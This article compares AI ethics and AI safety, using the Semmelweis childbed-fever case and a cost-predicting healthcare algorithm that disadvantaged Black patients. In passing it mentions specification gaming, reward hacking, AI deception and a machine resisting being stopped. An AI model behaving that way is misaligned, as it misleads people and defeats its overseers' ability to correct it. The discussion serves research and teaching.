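# Shared failure mechanisms in AI ethics and AI safety

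## Two research fields and the words each uses

AI ethics and AI safety are both fields of research on how artificial intelligence goes wrong. AI ethics covers the harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, lost privacy and unaccountable decisions. AI safety covers how to keep capable AI systems doing what people intend, including how to prevent catastrophic failures. Researchers in the two fields often describe similar-looking failures in different words. When those failures have the same cause, a remedy from one field may work in the other, but borrowing it wastes effort if the similarity is only superficial.

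### Where the fields came from

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the present form of both fields to the mid-2010s, when AI systems came into practical use. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to earlier work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the social study of how technology gets made and used). The field gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. Its best-known conference is FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (ACM FAccT, 2026) reports that the ninth conference, held in 2026, received a record 985 full papers, 21.3% more than the year before. Another conference is AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Typical questions in AI ethics are whether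 a hiring system rates women below equally qualified men and who must answer for an automated decision that turns out wrong.

The worry behind AI safety dates back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in an essay that machines might come to dominate people. The modern field grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then popularized the thought experiment of the paperclip maximizer, an AI that converts everything within reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year by machine-learning researchers, turned a philosophical worry into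 a technical agenda of five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily check), safe exploration, and robustness to distribution shift.

Much of the money for this work comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups concerned with transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. A lot of safety research happens inside companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research. It often appears as a preprint or on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, without going through a conference. Researchers typically ask how to state a goal so that a machine pursues what people meant, and whether a system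 that behaves well in tests will also do so elsewhere.

According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame the social arrangements that a system encodes and amplifies. Ethics researchers also ask whose values the objective represents.

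### Some terms from machine learning

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples, called training data. For a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, the training data are one record per past borrower, with income, debts and so on. Each record has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In this case, the label is whether the borrower repaid.

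The objective is the quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. For the bank's model it could be the average, over all the records, of

loss(prediction, label),

where the loss is zero for a correct prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, a little at a time, until this average stops falling. What the bank wants beyond that has no influence on the result unless someone builds it into the data or the objective.

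Other systems take actions, and their objective is usually a reward, which is a number the system receives after it acts. Training adjusts the system to increase its total reward over time. For example, a program that controls an office's heating might receive one point for every hour the thermometer reads 20 degrees.

The thermometer reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal. The intended goal is what the people responsible for a system, or those it affects, want it to achieve, which in this case is comfortable staff. A program that kept only the thermometer warm would get a perfect score. The bank's label is also a proxy, because it uses repayment to represent creditworthiness, and the bank has no record of whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

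Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. If the bank trains its model on loans from a boom and uses it in a recession, the patterns it learned may no longer hold, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Three pairs of failures

A healthcare algorithm discriminated against Black patients because it predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. This resembles what AI safety researchers call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended goal.

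Biased training data misrepresents a group of people, and a model trained on that data may treat the group worse. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the training signal was correct.

A recommender, the program that picks a user's next post or video, can learn to change what the user wants, because some users are easier to please than others. A deceptive AI system causes someone to believe something false because that belief serves the system's aim.

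Roytburg and Miller compiled keyword lists for both fields from survey articles. The terms below come from those lists.

| Pair | Words in AI ethics | Words in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare algorithm and specification gaming | algorithmic discrimination, disparate impact, racial bias | specification gaming, reward hacking, Goodhart's law |
| Biased training data and goal misgeneralization | data bias, stereotyping, marginalization | distributional shift, out-of-distribution, goal misalignment |
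| Manipulative recommenders and deceptive AI | attention economy, human autonomy, power asymmetry | AI deception, strategic manipulation, honesty |

Disparate impact is a legal term for a rule that looks neutral but falls harder on one group. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Most ethics terms describe an injury, or the people and conditions it depends on, while most safety terms describe a fault in how a system relates to its goal. The same event can therefore be described with terms from both fields, so the difference in vocabulary is weak evidence that the causes differ.

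### "Near term" and "long term"

Public argument between the fields has a poor vocabulary of its own. Commentators often present it as a quarrel between people who care about the "near term" and people who care about the "long term". In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing.

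Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate matters: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be "near" in one respect and "long" in another. For example, injustice from algorithms already in use might last for generations, and a binary split leaves nobody responsible for studying that. The split also leads people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but critics pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close.

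Bristow and colleagues go further and object to nearly every label in use. They consider "near term" inaccurate because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and "long term" inaccurate because loss of control over AI may do serious harm within a decade, if it has not already. They find "ethics" misleading because concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and "safety" misleading if it covers only extinction, since a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the person it picks out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest fix, which is to count as AI safety any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. That definition would place most of AI ethics inside AI safety. They argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their own field.

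None of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions concerns how a failure arises. Two failures can be at opposite ends of all four and still have the same cause, so the terms don't help compare the three pairs.

### How separate the fields are

Two studies have tried to measure how separate the fields are. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely safety, 2,959 purely ethics and 609 mixed. They scored authors in the same way, based on their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were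 between authors in the same field.

If authors from both fields paired off at random, about half the links would stay within a field, so the figure looks large. But it is uncertain because the papers were sorted into fields by imprecise keywords. For example, "explainability" counts as a safety word, though ethics researchers use it constantly. Tested alone on hand-labelled papers, the keyword filter wrongly flagged 41.3% of the time for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model agreed with human annotators in more than 90% of 120 test cases, but it was used only to select papers for the study.

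The design is also partly circular, because an author's label comes from the author's papers, so two people who write a paper together automatically share part of their label. An author with only safety papers can never be linked to one with only ethics papers, because a joint paper would give at least one of them a mixed record. Links across the fields must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned these authors to one side or the other. They compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes the built-in similarity between co-authors' labels, which makes the test too easy to pass. The real separation is probably lower than 83.1%, but it is hard to guess by how much.

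Their abstract adds that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The underlying result is about authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaboration from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With shuffled labels, the share is still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the ordinary shape of co-authorship networks, where a few prolific people sit on most routes between any two groups. The distance between the fields is also modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs.

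The study also leaves out journals, preprints and forum posts, where much safety work appears, and researchers can read each other's work without writing papers together. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, and found that those with technical specialties collaborate across disciplines less often. Most of their respondents came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together, so the sample probably overrepresents people who are open to working with the other field.

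For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, drawing the safety papers partly from a list of 35 labs and other organizations. They used a language model to score the content of each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one frame. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low on the two scales give four modes. The counts below omit 19 papers that had no full text online.

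| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). One example is the argument that people who fear losing control over AI assume systems that work far better than deployed ones do. Safety papers take up the other field's concerns more often than ethics papers do, through both bridging and coexistence.

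The 95.4% figure measures how rarely researchers in one field write about the other. Under the scoring instructions, using the other field's concepts or methods does not count as engagement, so an ethics paper about reward models counts as disengaged unless it discusses AI safety as a field. Few papers in any specialty discuss a neighboring one, and the figure is compatible with a great deal of work on common problems.

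The scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had scored as disengaged. Agreement between their scores and the model's (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their own scores where they were convinced, so the higher figures are not independent confirmation. They also checked only 100 of more than 3,300 disengaged papers, so they may have missed some engagement.

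Their topic map is more useful for comparing failures, although nobody checked the model's topic labels against independent human judgement. It shows that both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, data transparency and malicious use. Two other shared topics, incorrectly specified system requirements and distribution shift, are relevant to the three pairs. In studies of distribution shift, safety researchers measure the loss of performance and ethics researchers measure the loss of fairness.

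Papers that engage with the other field most often do so over values. Roughly a third of the bridging and confrontation papers deal with moral reasoning or with learning a reward from human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Both fields also work on technical robustness, safety researchers much more than ethics researchers, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers which engage with the other field or integrate its concerns almost never address it. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontation papers address robustness and resistance to attacks, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers, and only one of the 72 coexistence papers deals with noisy data and outliers. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules given to the model, under which a paper does not integrate the fields merely by combining a fairness metric with a robustness technique or by showing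 how a technical fault leads to discrimination. The 3,373 disengaged papers could therefore include work that would connect the three pairs.

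## What it means for two failures to share a mechanism

Differences in vocabulary and resemblances between two failures are both weak evidence about whether they have the same cause. Deciding requires knowing what a causal process consists of and when two processes count as the same. Philosophers of science have worked on both questions, mostly with examples from biology.

### What a mechanism is

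*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing conditions. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules that drift across a small gap and bind to receptors on the second, which changes the second cell's voltage. The organization matters because the molecules would not reach the second cell if the two were too far apart.

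An AI failure can have a mechanism in this sense. In the example of the office heating program that warms only its thermometer, the parts are the program, a heater, the thermometer and the staff. The main activity is training, which strengthens whatever behavior raised the reading, whether or not it also warmed the staff.

Machamer and colleagues use "schema" for an abstract description of a type of mechanism, and "sketch" for a description with gaps where nobody can yet explain how one stage leads to the next. An account that goes straight from "biased data" to "biased decisions", for example, is a sketch.

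Some philosophers object that this notion of a mechanism is so broad that it is trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* answers by listing things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, mere sequences of events and taxonomies. So putting two failures under one heading in a taxonomy of AI risks does not show that they share a mechanism. They share one only if they have a common causal structure, such that the same kind of change would prevent both.

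### Weaker kinds of similarity

Two failures can have the same outcome and different mechanisms. Infections and heatstroke both raise a patient's temperature, but antibiotics can treat some infections and not heatstroke. Two hiring tools might reject women at the same rate, one because it learned from the decisions of prejudiced managers and the other because a bug discards applications that mention maternity leave. According to Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, doctors until the late nineteenth century characterized diseases by symptoms and anatomy, so cases of the same disease did not need to share a cause. "Disparate impact" likewise refers to an injury without specifying its cause.

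Two failures can share an upstream cause without sharing a mechanism. A company that rushes its products might release a chatbot that leaks customers' addresses and a car that brakes too late. More time might have prevented both, but knowing how to fix the leak wouldn't help anyone fix the brakes. A change that prevents both failures is therefore evidence of a shared mechanism only if it acts on the path between the system's design and the harm, not on an earlier cause such as the company's haste.

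The weakest similarity is a mere analogy. Economists say that an economy overheats, as an engine does, but nobody can treat inflation with coolant.

### Three tests

Two failures pass the structure test if their parts correspond one to one. *Mechanisms, Types, and Abstractions* (2022) proposes that a mechanism is an abstraction that relates types of entities and activities as a directed graph does, with points joined by arrows. Applying the test means drawing both failures as graphs and trying to pair every point and arrow in the first with a counterpart in the second.

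When one description of a mechanism includes a part that another lacks, the mechanisms may really differ, or one description may be incomplete. Machamer and colleagues give an example from the 1950s, when two fields were studying how cells make proteins. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram in 1953 that showed where the energy came from but had no step that put the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in order. The molecular biologist James Watson's 1954 diagram was mostly about the order, which he wrongly attributed to amino acids fitting into holes in RNA. The two diagrams had little in common, yet both were about the same mechanism, and working it out took entities and activities from both fields.

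The intervention test is whether the same kind of change prevents both failures. It relies on a common account of causation, roughly that one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Since two AI systems rarely have the same code or data, the changes only need to be of the same kind, such as replacing the proxy with a better one.

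The prediction test is whether the same conditions make both failures worse. It is useful when nobody can try the remedy, but it is weaker evidence. Two failures may get worse together because of a common upstream cause, without sharing a mechanism. A condition may also seem to have no effect because it is already past the level where more of it makes a difference.

The tests can give conflicting results. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) mentions rusting, burning and breathing as processes scientists might have reason to unify. Rusting and burning are both reactions with oxygen, and keeping oxygen away prevents both. But water puts out most fires and makes iron rust faster. The two mechanisms are partly the same, so some remedies work on both and others don't. If no remedy for one failure works on the other, the failures are only similar. The intervention test should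 count most, because we compare failures to find out whether a remedy for one would work on the other.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s, the Vienna maternity hospital had two clinics, one where medical students trained and one where midwives did. The clinics took turns admitting patients, usually for a day at a time. The James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* describes this as an accidental controlled trial, because nobody assigned women to a clinic according to their condition. Almost all the deaths were from childbed fever, which set in soon after delivery, and women in the medical students' clinic died about two and a half times as often as women in the midwives' clinic.

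Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the first clinic, could not explain the difference. In March 1847 he learned that his colleague Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, had died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. As Semmelweis recounts in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*, Kolletschka had inflammation of the lymph vessels and of the membranes around the lungs, heart, abdominal organs and brain. The women who died of childbed fever had the same inflammations. Semmelweis concluded that Kolletschka and the women had died of the same disease, and that it must therefore have had the same cause.

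That is an inference from a shared outcome, and it was not obvious at the time. An essay in *Orvostörténeti közlemények 97-99* (1982) recounts that Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant, rejected the idea that every case of childbed fever had a common cause. But Semmelweis could also match the parts of the two cases. A knife had carried matter from a corpse into Kolletschka's blood through a cut. Medical students also handled corpses, then examined women in labour with hands that still smelled of the autopsy room after washing with soap. The students' hands corresponded to the knife, and the womb, torn in childbirth, corresponded to the cut finger.

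In mid-May 1847, Semmelweis began requiring everyone to wash in a chlorine solution before examining patients. That month, 36 of 294 deliveries in the first clinic ended in the mother's death (12.2%). From June to December, 56 of 1,841 did (3.0%). The longer record combines figures from Semmelweis and the James Lind Library.

| Period | Deaths in the first clinic (students) | Deaths in the second clinic (midwives) |
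|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |
| 1848–1859 | 1,712 of 47,938 (3.6%) | 1,248 of 40,770 (3.1%) |

Between 1846 and 1848, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points in the first clinic and 1.5 in the second, so other causes probably explain only a little of the first clinic's drop. The rate was unusually low in 1848, but the gap between the clinics stayed small for the next decade.

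The hypothesis also fits the conditions that made the fever more or less common. As *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* explains, women whose labour lasted more than a day were at high risk, because doctors examined them several times. Whole rows of patients fell ill together, because doctors went from one bed to the next. Women who gave birth in the street were not examined in this way and rarely fell ill. Crowding, a rival explanation, fits the records much less well. In January 1846, the busiest month, the first clinic had 336 births and a death rate of 13.4%. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, counts 24 other months, out of 76 on record, with fewer births and a higher death rate.

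Scholl also points out that successful hand-washing does not by itself establish the mechanism. Washing would have worked just as well if traces of the chlorine solution had cured the fever and matter from corpses had played no part in causing it. In nine experiments, Semmelweis tried to settle the question by putting pus and similar fluids into the wombs of rabbits, which then died with changes much like those of childbed fever. The experiments were crude, with large doses and, as far as anyone knows, no controls, but they addressed the right question, whether such matter can get from the womb into the blood and cause the disease.

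Semmelweis ran only half of the intervention test. The chlorine washing prevented childbed fever, but nobody in Vienna had shown that disinfection also prevented infected wounds like Kolletschka's. Joseph Lister supplied that half in surgery, where he established antiseptic methods without having heard of Semmelweis. Semmelweis's own work had very little effect on medical practice, according to the James Lind Library. Maternity hospitals adopted Lister's methods from surgery in the 1880s, and deaths there fell dramatically within a few years.

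### Two names for one thing, and one name for two

People who regarded childbed fever and Kolletschka's infection as separate diseases because they had separate names committed the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two names must refer to two things. The jingle fallacy is the opposite assumption, that things with the same name must be the same. Both terms come from psychology, where "grit" and "persistence" are probably an example of the jangle fallacy, since the traits they describe overlap.

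"Memory" is a case of jingle, where one word covers different things. Craver describes the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to stop life-threatening seizures. Afterward, H.M. could no longer retain new facts or events but could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded, with support from animal studies, that these two kinds of memory have different mechanisms. Craver adds that two mechanisms can fail separately and still be of the same kind. One kidney can fail while the other works, yet both filter blood in the same way. Any two AI systems can also fail separately, so separate failure isn't enough to show that their mechanisms differ in kind.

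The two fallacies cause different problems. *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (Improbable Research, 2020) quotes the psychologist Jack Block, who wrote that jingle "suggests agreements that do not exist", while jangle leads researchers to reinvent old ideas under new labels. In AI ethics and AI safety, jangle would lead researchers to solve the same problem twice, and jingle would lead them to borrow a remedy that doesn't work.

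The word "alignment" is prone to the jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating different things as the same because they share a name. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes aligning a system with people's preferences from aligning it with their values, and treats alignment with values as the goal. An assistant that orders cigarettes for someone who is trying to quit might be aligned with that person's preferences but not with their values.

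### How much detail to include

Whether two failures share a mechanism depends on how abstractly we describe them. Any two match if we describe them only as something going wrong, and no two match in full detail, so someone who wants a particular answer could choose the level of detail that gives it.

Semmelweis faced a practical version of this problem in October 1847. At first, examiners had to wash in chlorine when they entered the labour room, but only with soap between patients, since there were no corpses in the room. Then the clinic admitted a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus, and the examiners began their rounds at her bed. Of the twelve women then giving birth, eleven died. Semmelweis decided that matter from living patients could also cause the fever, and extended the chlorine washing to cover it.

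| Description of the cause | Cases it covers | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the hospital makes patients ill | Every illness that begins there | Nothing in particular |
| Decaying matter enters the blood from a hand or an instrument | Kolletschka, women examined after autopsies, the October outbreak | Disinfect after contact with any such matter |
| Matter from a corpse enters the blood from a hand or an instrument | Kolletschka, women examined after autopsies | Disinfect after autopsies |
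| Matter from a corpse enters the blood through a knife cut | Kolletschka | Handle autopsy knives more carefully |

The useful level of description is the most abstract one that still specifies what to change, here the second row of the table. The first row covers more cases but suggests no remedy. The third was Semmelweis's original view, and it left out women whom the same remedy could have saved. For the heating program, a useful description might be that training raised a proxy that could go up without making the staff more comfortable. That description suggests changing the proxy, and it could apply to systems unrelated to heating.

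This choice of level depends on a purpose. Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type always involves some convention. That seems right, but it does not make the answer arbitrary. Once someone has named a remedy, whether it works on both failures is a question of fact. Naming the remedy first also makes it harder to adjust the description until the failures match. Two failures can therefore share a mechanism with respect to one remedy but not another.

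### One alignment problem or several

Some authors treat the failures that both fields study as a single problem, most famously Brian Christian in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). According to a LessWrong review, *"The Alignment Problem" by Brian Christian*, the book starts with a Google image classifier that labelled Black people as gorillas, continues with algorithms that inform parole decisions, and later turns to reward design and corrigibility (people's ability to stop a machine). For a system that learns from rewards, Christian describes the problem as how to arrange the rewards to produce the behaviour people want.

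The remedies for these failures differ. The reviewer recommends more photographs of Black people for the image classifier, although commenters dispute that a lack of them was the cause. More data would not settle the parole case, where the reviewer sees a mathematical conflict between the most accurate prediction and equal treatment of different races. Neither more data nor a way to resolve that conflict would help with a capable machine that works around attempts to stop it because being stopped would interfere with its goal. By the intervention test, the book covers several mechanisms. The failures share an outcome, which is that a machine does something other than what people want. That is a good reason to discuss them in one book, but little reason to expect a fix for one to work on the others.

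Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, treat fairness, privacy, safety and trustworthiness as parts of value alignment, the problem of designing systems that achieve their specific objectives while respecting the broader values of society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also discusses algorithmic bias under value alignment. Osoba and colleagues use the broad frame because it makes conflicts between values easier to see. For example, collecting more data about a minority can make a model fairer to its members while putting their privacy at greater risk.

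Their main cases also have different mechanisms. In one, a child-welfare agency introduced a more accurate model for flagging high-risk cases, and caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified, for reasons still under investigation. In the other, simulated police forces used an algorithm that learned from records of discovered crime. It sent officers to places where they had already found crime, they found more there, and the new records reinforced the pattern. A remedy for the second would have to change how the police collect or use their records, which would not stop caseworkers from overriding a model too often. But Osoba and colleagues are right that both failures extend beyond the model. A graph for the structure test must include the people and institutions around an AI system, or it will leave out much of the policing loop.

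A narrower claim is that some but not all problems in AI ethics and AI safety overlap. The shared topics that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in the literature, such as distribution shift, support only this narrower claim, because two fields can study the same topic but deal with different mechanisms. It is also easier to test, because researchers can check one pair of failures and one remedy at a time.

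## A healthcare algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Outsiders usually have to guess why a commercial algorithm goes wrong, because companies seldom disclose their training data or objectives. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the healthcare algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, as well as the patients' later health. This let them trace the discrimination to one design decision and test the effect of changing it.

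### The program and the score

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, they apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year.

Ideally, the algorithm would estimate how much the program would help each patient. This causal effect is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers try to predict needs instead. Obermeyer and colleagues don't name the product they studied, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) identify it as Optum's ImpactPro in *Against Predictive Optimization*.

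The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. For each year, the algorithm calculated a patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The claims included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but the algorithm excluded race. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the program. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctor whether they would benefit.

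### Equal costs, unequal health

The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, average spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Such a score is calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group.

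Obermeyer and colleagues then asked whether the score was also calibrated for health, that is, whether

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where R is the risk score, H is the number of active chronic conditions and E is an average. It wasn't. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia. Judging by earlier studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

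The two results are compatible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had lower bills for surgery and specialists but higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit late treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the lower spending such as lack of transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

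Black patients cost 12% more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), and their average score was slightly higher, but they had 58% more active chronic conditions. Someone who compared only the two groups' average scores would have seen no sign of discrimination against Black patients.

To measure the effect on the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm could know in advance, so 46.5% is better evidence of the disparity's size than of what a better algorithm would achieve.

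### Why accurate cost predictions misjudge health

A simplified model shows why the algorithm could not be right about both cost and health. Suppose that White patients with h chronic conditions cost a + bh dollars a year on average, where b is the cost of one more condition. Suppose that equally sick Black patients cost d dollars less, and that both relationships hold at every score. If the score is calibrated on cost, Black and White patients with a score of r both cost r on average. Then

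a + b·h(White) = r = a + b·h(Black) − d,

where h(White) and h(Black) are the average numbers of conditions in the two groups at that score. Rearranging gives

h(Black) − h(White) = d / b.

If less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, Black patients must be sicker than White patients with the same score. For example, if that gap were $1,800 and each condition cost $3,000, Black patients would have 0.6 more conditions at every score. Real costs don't follow a straight line, but the conclusion still holds if, among patients with the same score, sicker patients cost more and Black patients cost less than equally sick White ones.

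Predicting cost more accurately doesn't help, since even a perfect forecast leaves the gap d / b. Removing race from the inputs doesn't help either, because a patient's past bills and procedures already reflect the lower spending on Black patients. An algorithm that used only diagnoses might score equally sick patients alike, but it would then overestimate what Black patients cost. A developer who judged it by its cost predictions would count that as an error and try to correct it.

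This also explains a surprising result in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), which uses the data that Obermeyer and colleagues made public. The paper compares a simple and a complex model, both trained to predict future costs. The simple model found more high-need patients, however many places the program had. The complex model used its additional information about future costs to rank expensive patients ahead of sick ones.

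### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

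| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models capture fairly similar amounts of cost and illness, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last. A health system that wanted to prevent avoidable costs would lose almost nothing by replacing the total-cost model with the illness model, which captures 18.2% of those costs instead of 18.7%. Only the label differed between the models, which is strong evidence that the label caused the difference in the share of Black patients.

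The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the sample, inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84% by the paper's counts. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, gives the reduction as 86%.

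Recorded illness is also a proxy, since doctors can only diagnose patients who come in. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes how a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimates everyone's risk, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital's records missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap was larger than 26.3%, and the new label removed less of it than the count suggests.

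### How little doctors corrected

Doctors saw the algorithm's scores alongside information from patients' records. Their judgement and administrative rules determined the final decision about who joined the program. The patients who joined accounted for 1.3% of the yearly patient records, and 19.2% of these patients were Black.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with simulated ways of filling the same number of places. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given a group that was 18.3% Black. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.83), so the doctors may have corrected none of it. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness among those with similar scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, and choosing by predicted illness alone would have raised it to 29.2%.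 The comparison with real doctors is rough because the simulations leave out eligibility rules that the data did not record, but it gives little support to the idea that human review makes up for a badly chosen label.

### How ethics researchers describe the fault

Data scientists have to turn a vague goal, such as "find the patients who need help", into a variable that a model can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, call this problem formulation and argue that many questions of fairness depend on it. One of them spent six months with a corporate data science team and followed a project for a company they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers.

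CarCorp wanted better leads. The team decided that a good lead was one a dealer would finance, but few dealers shared records of their decisions. The team switched to credit scores because people in the business believed that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and the resulting models were barely better than chance at separating people near the cut-off. The company halted the project.

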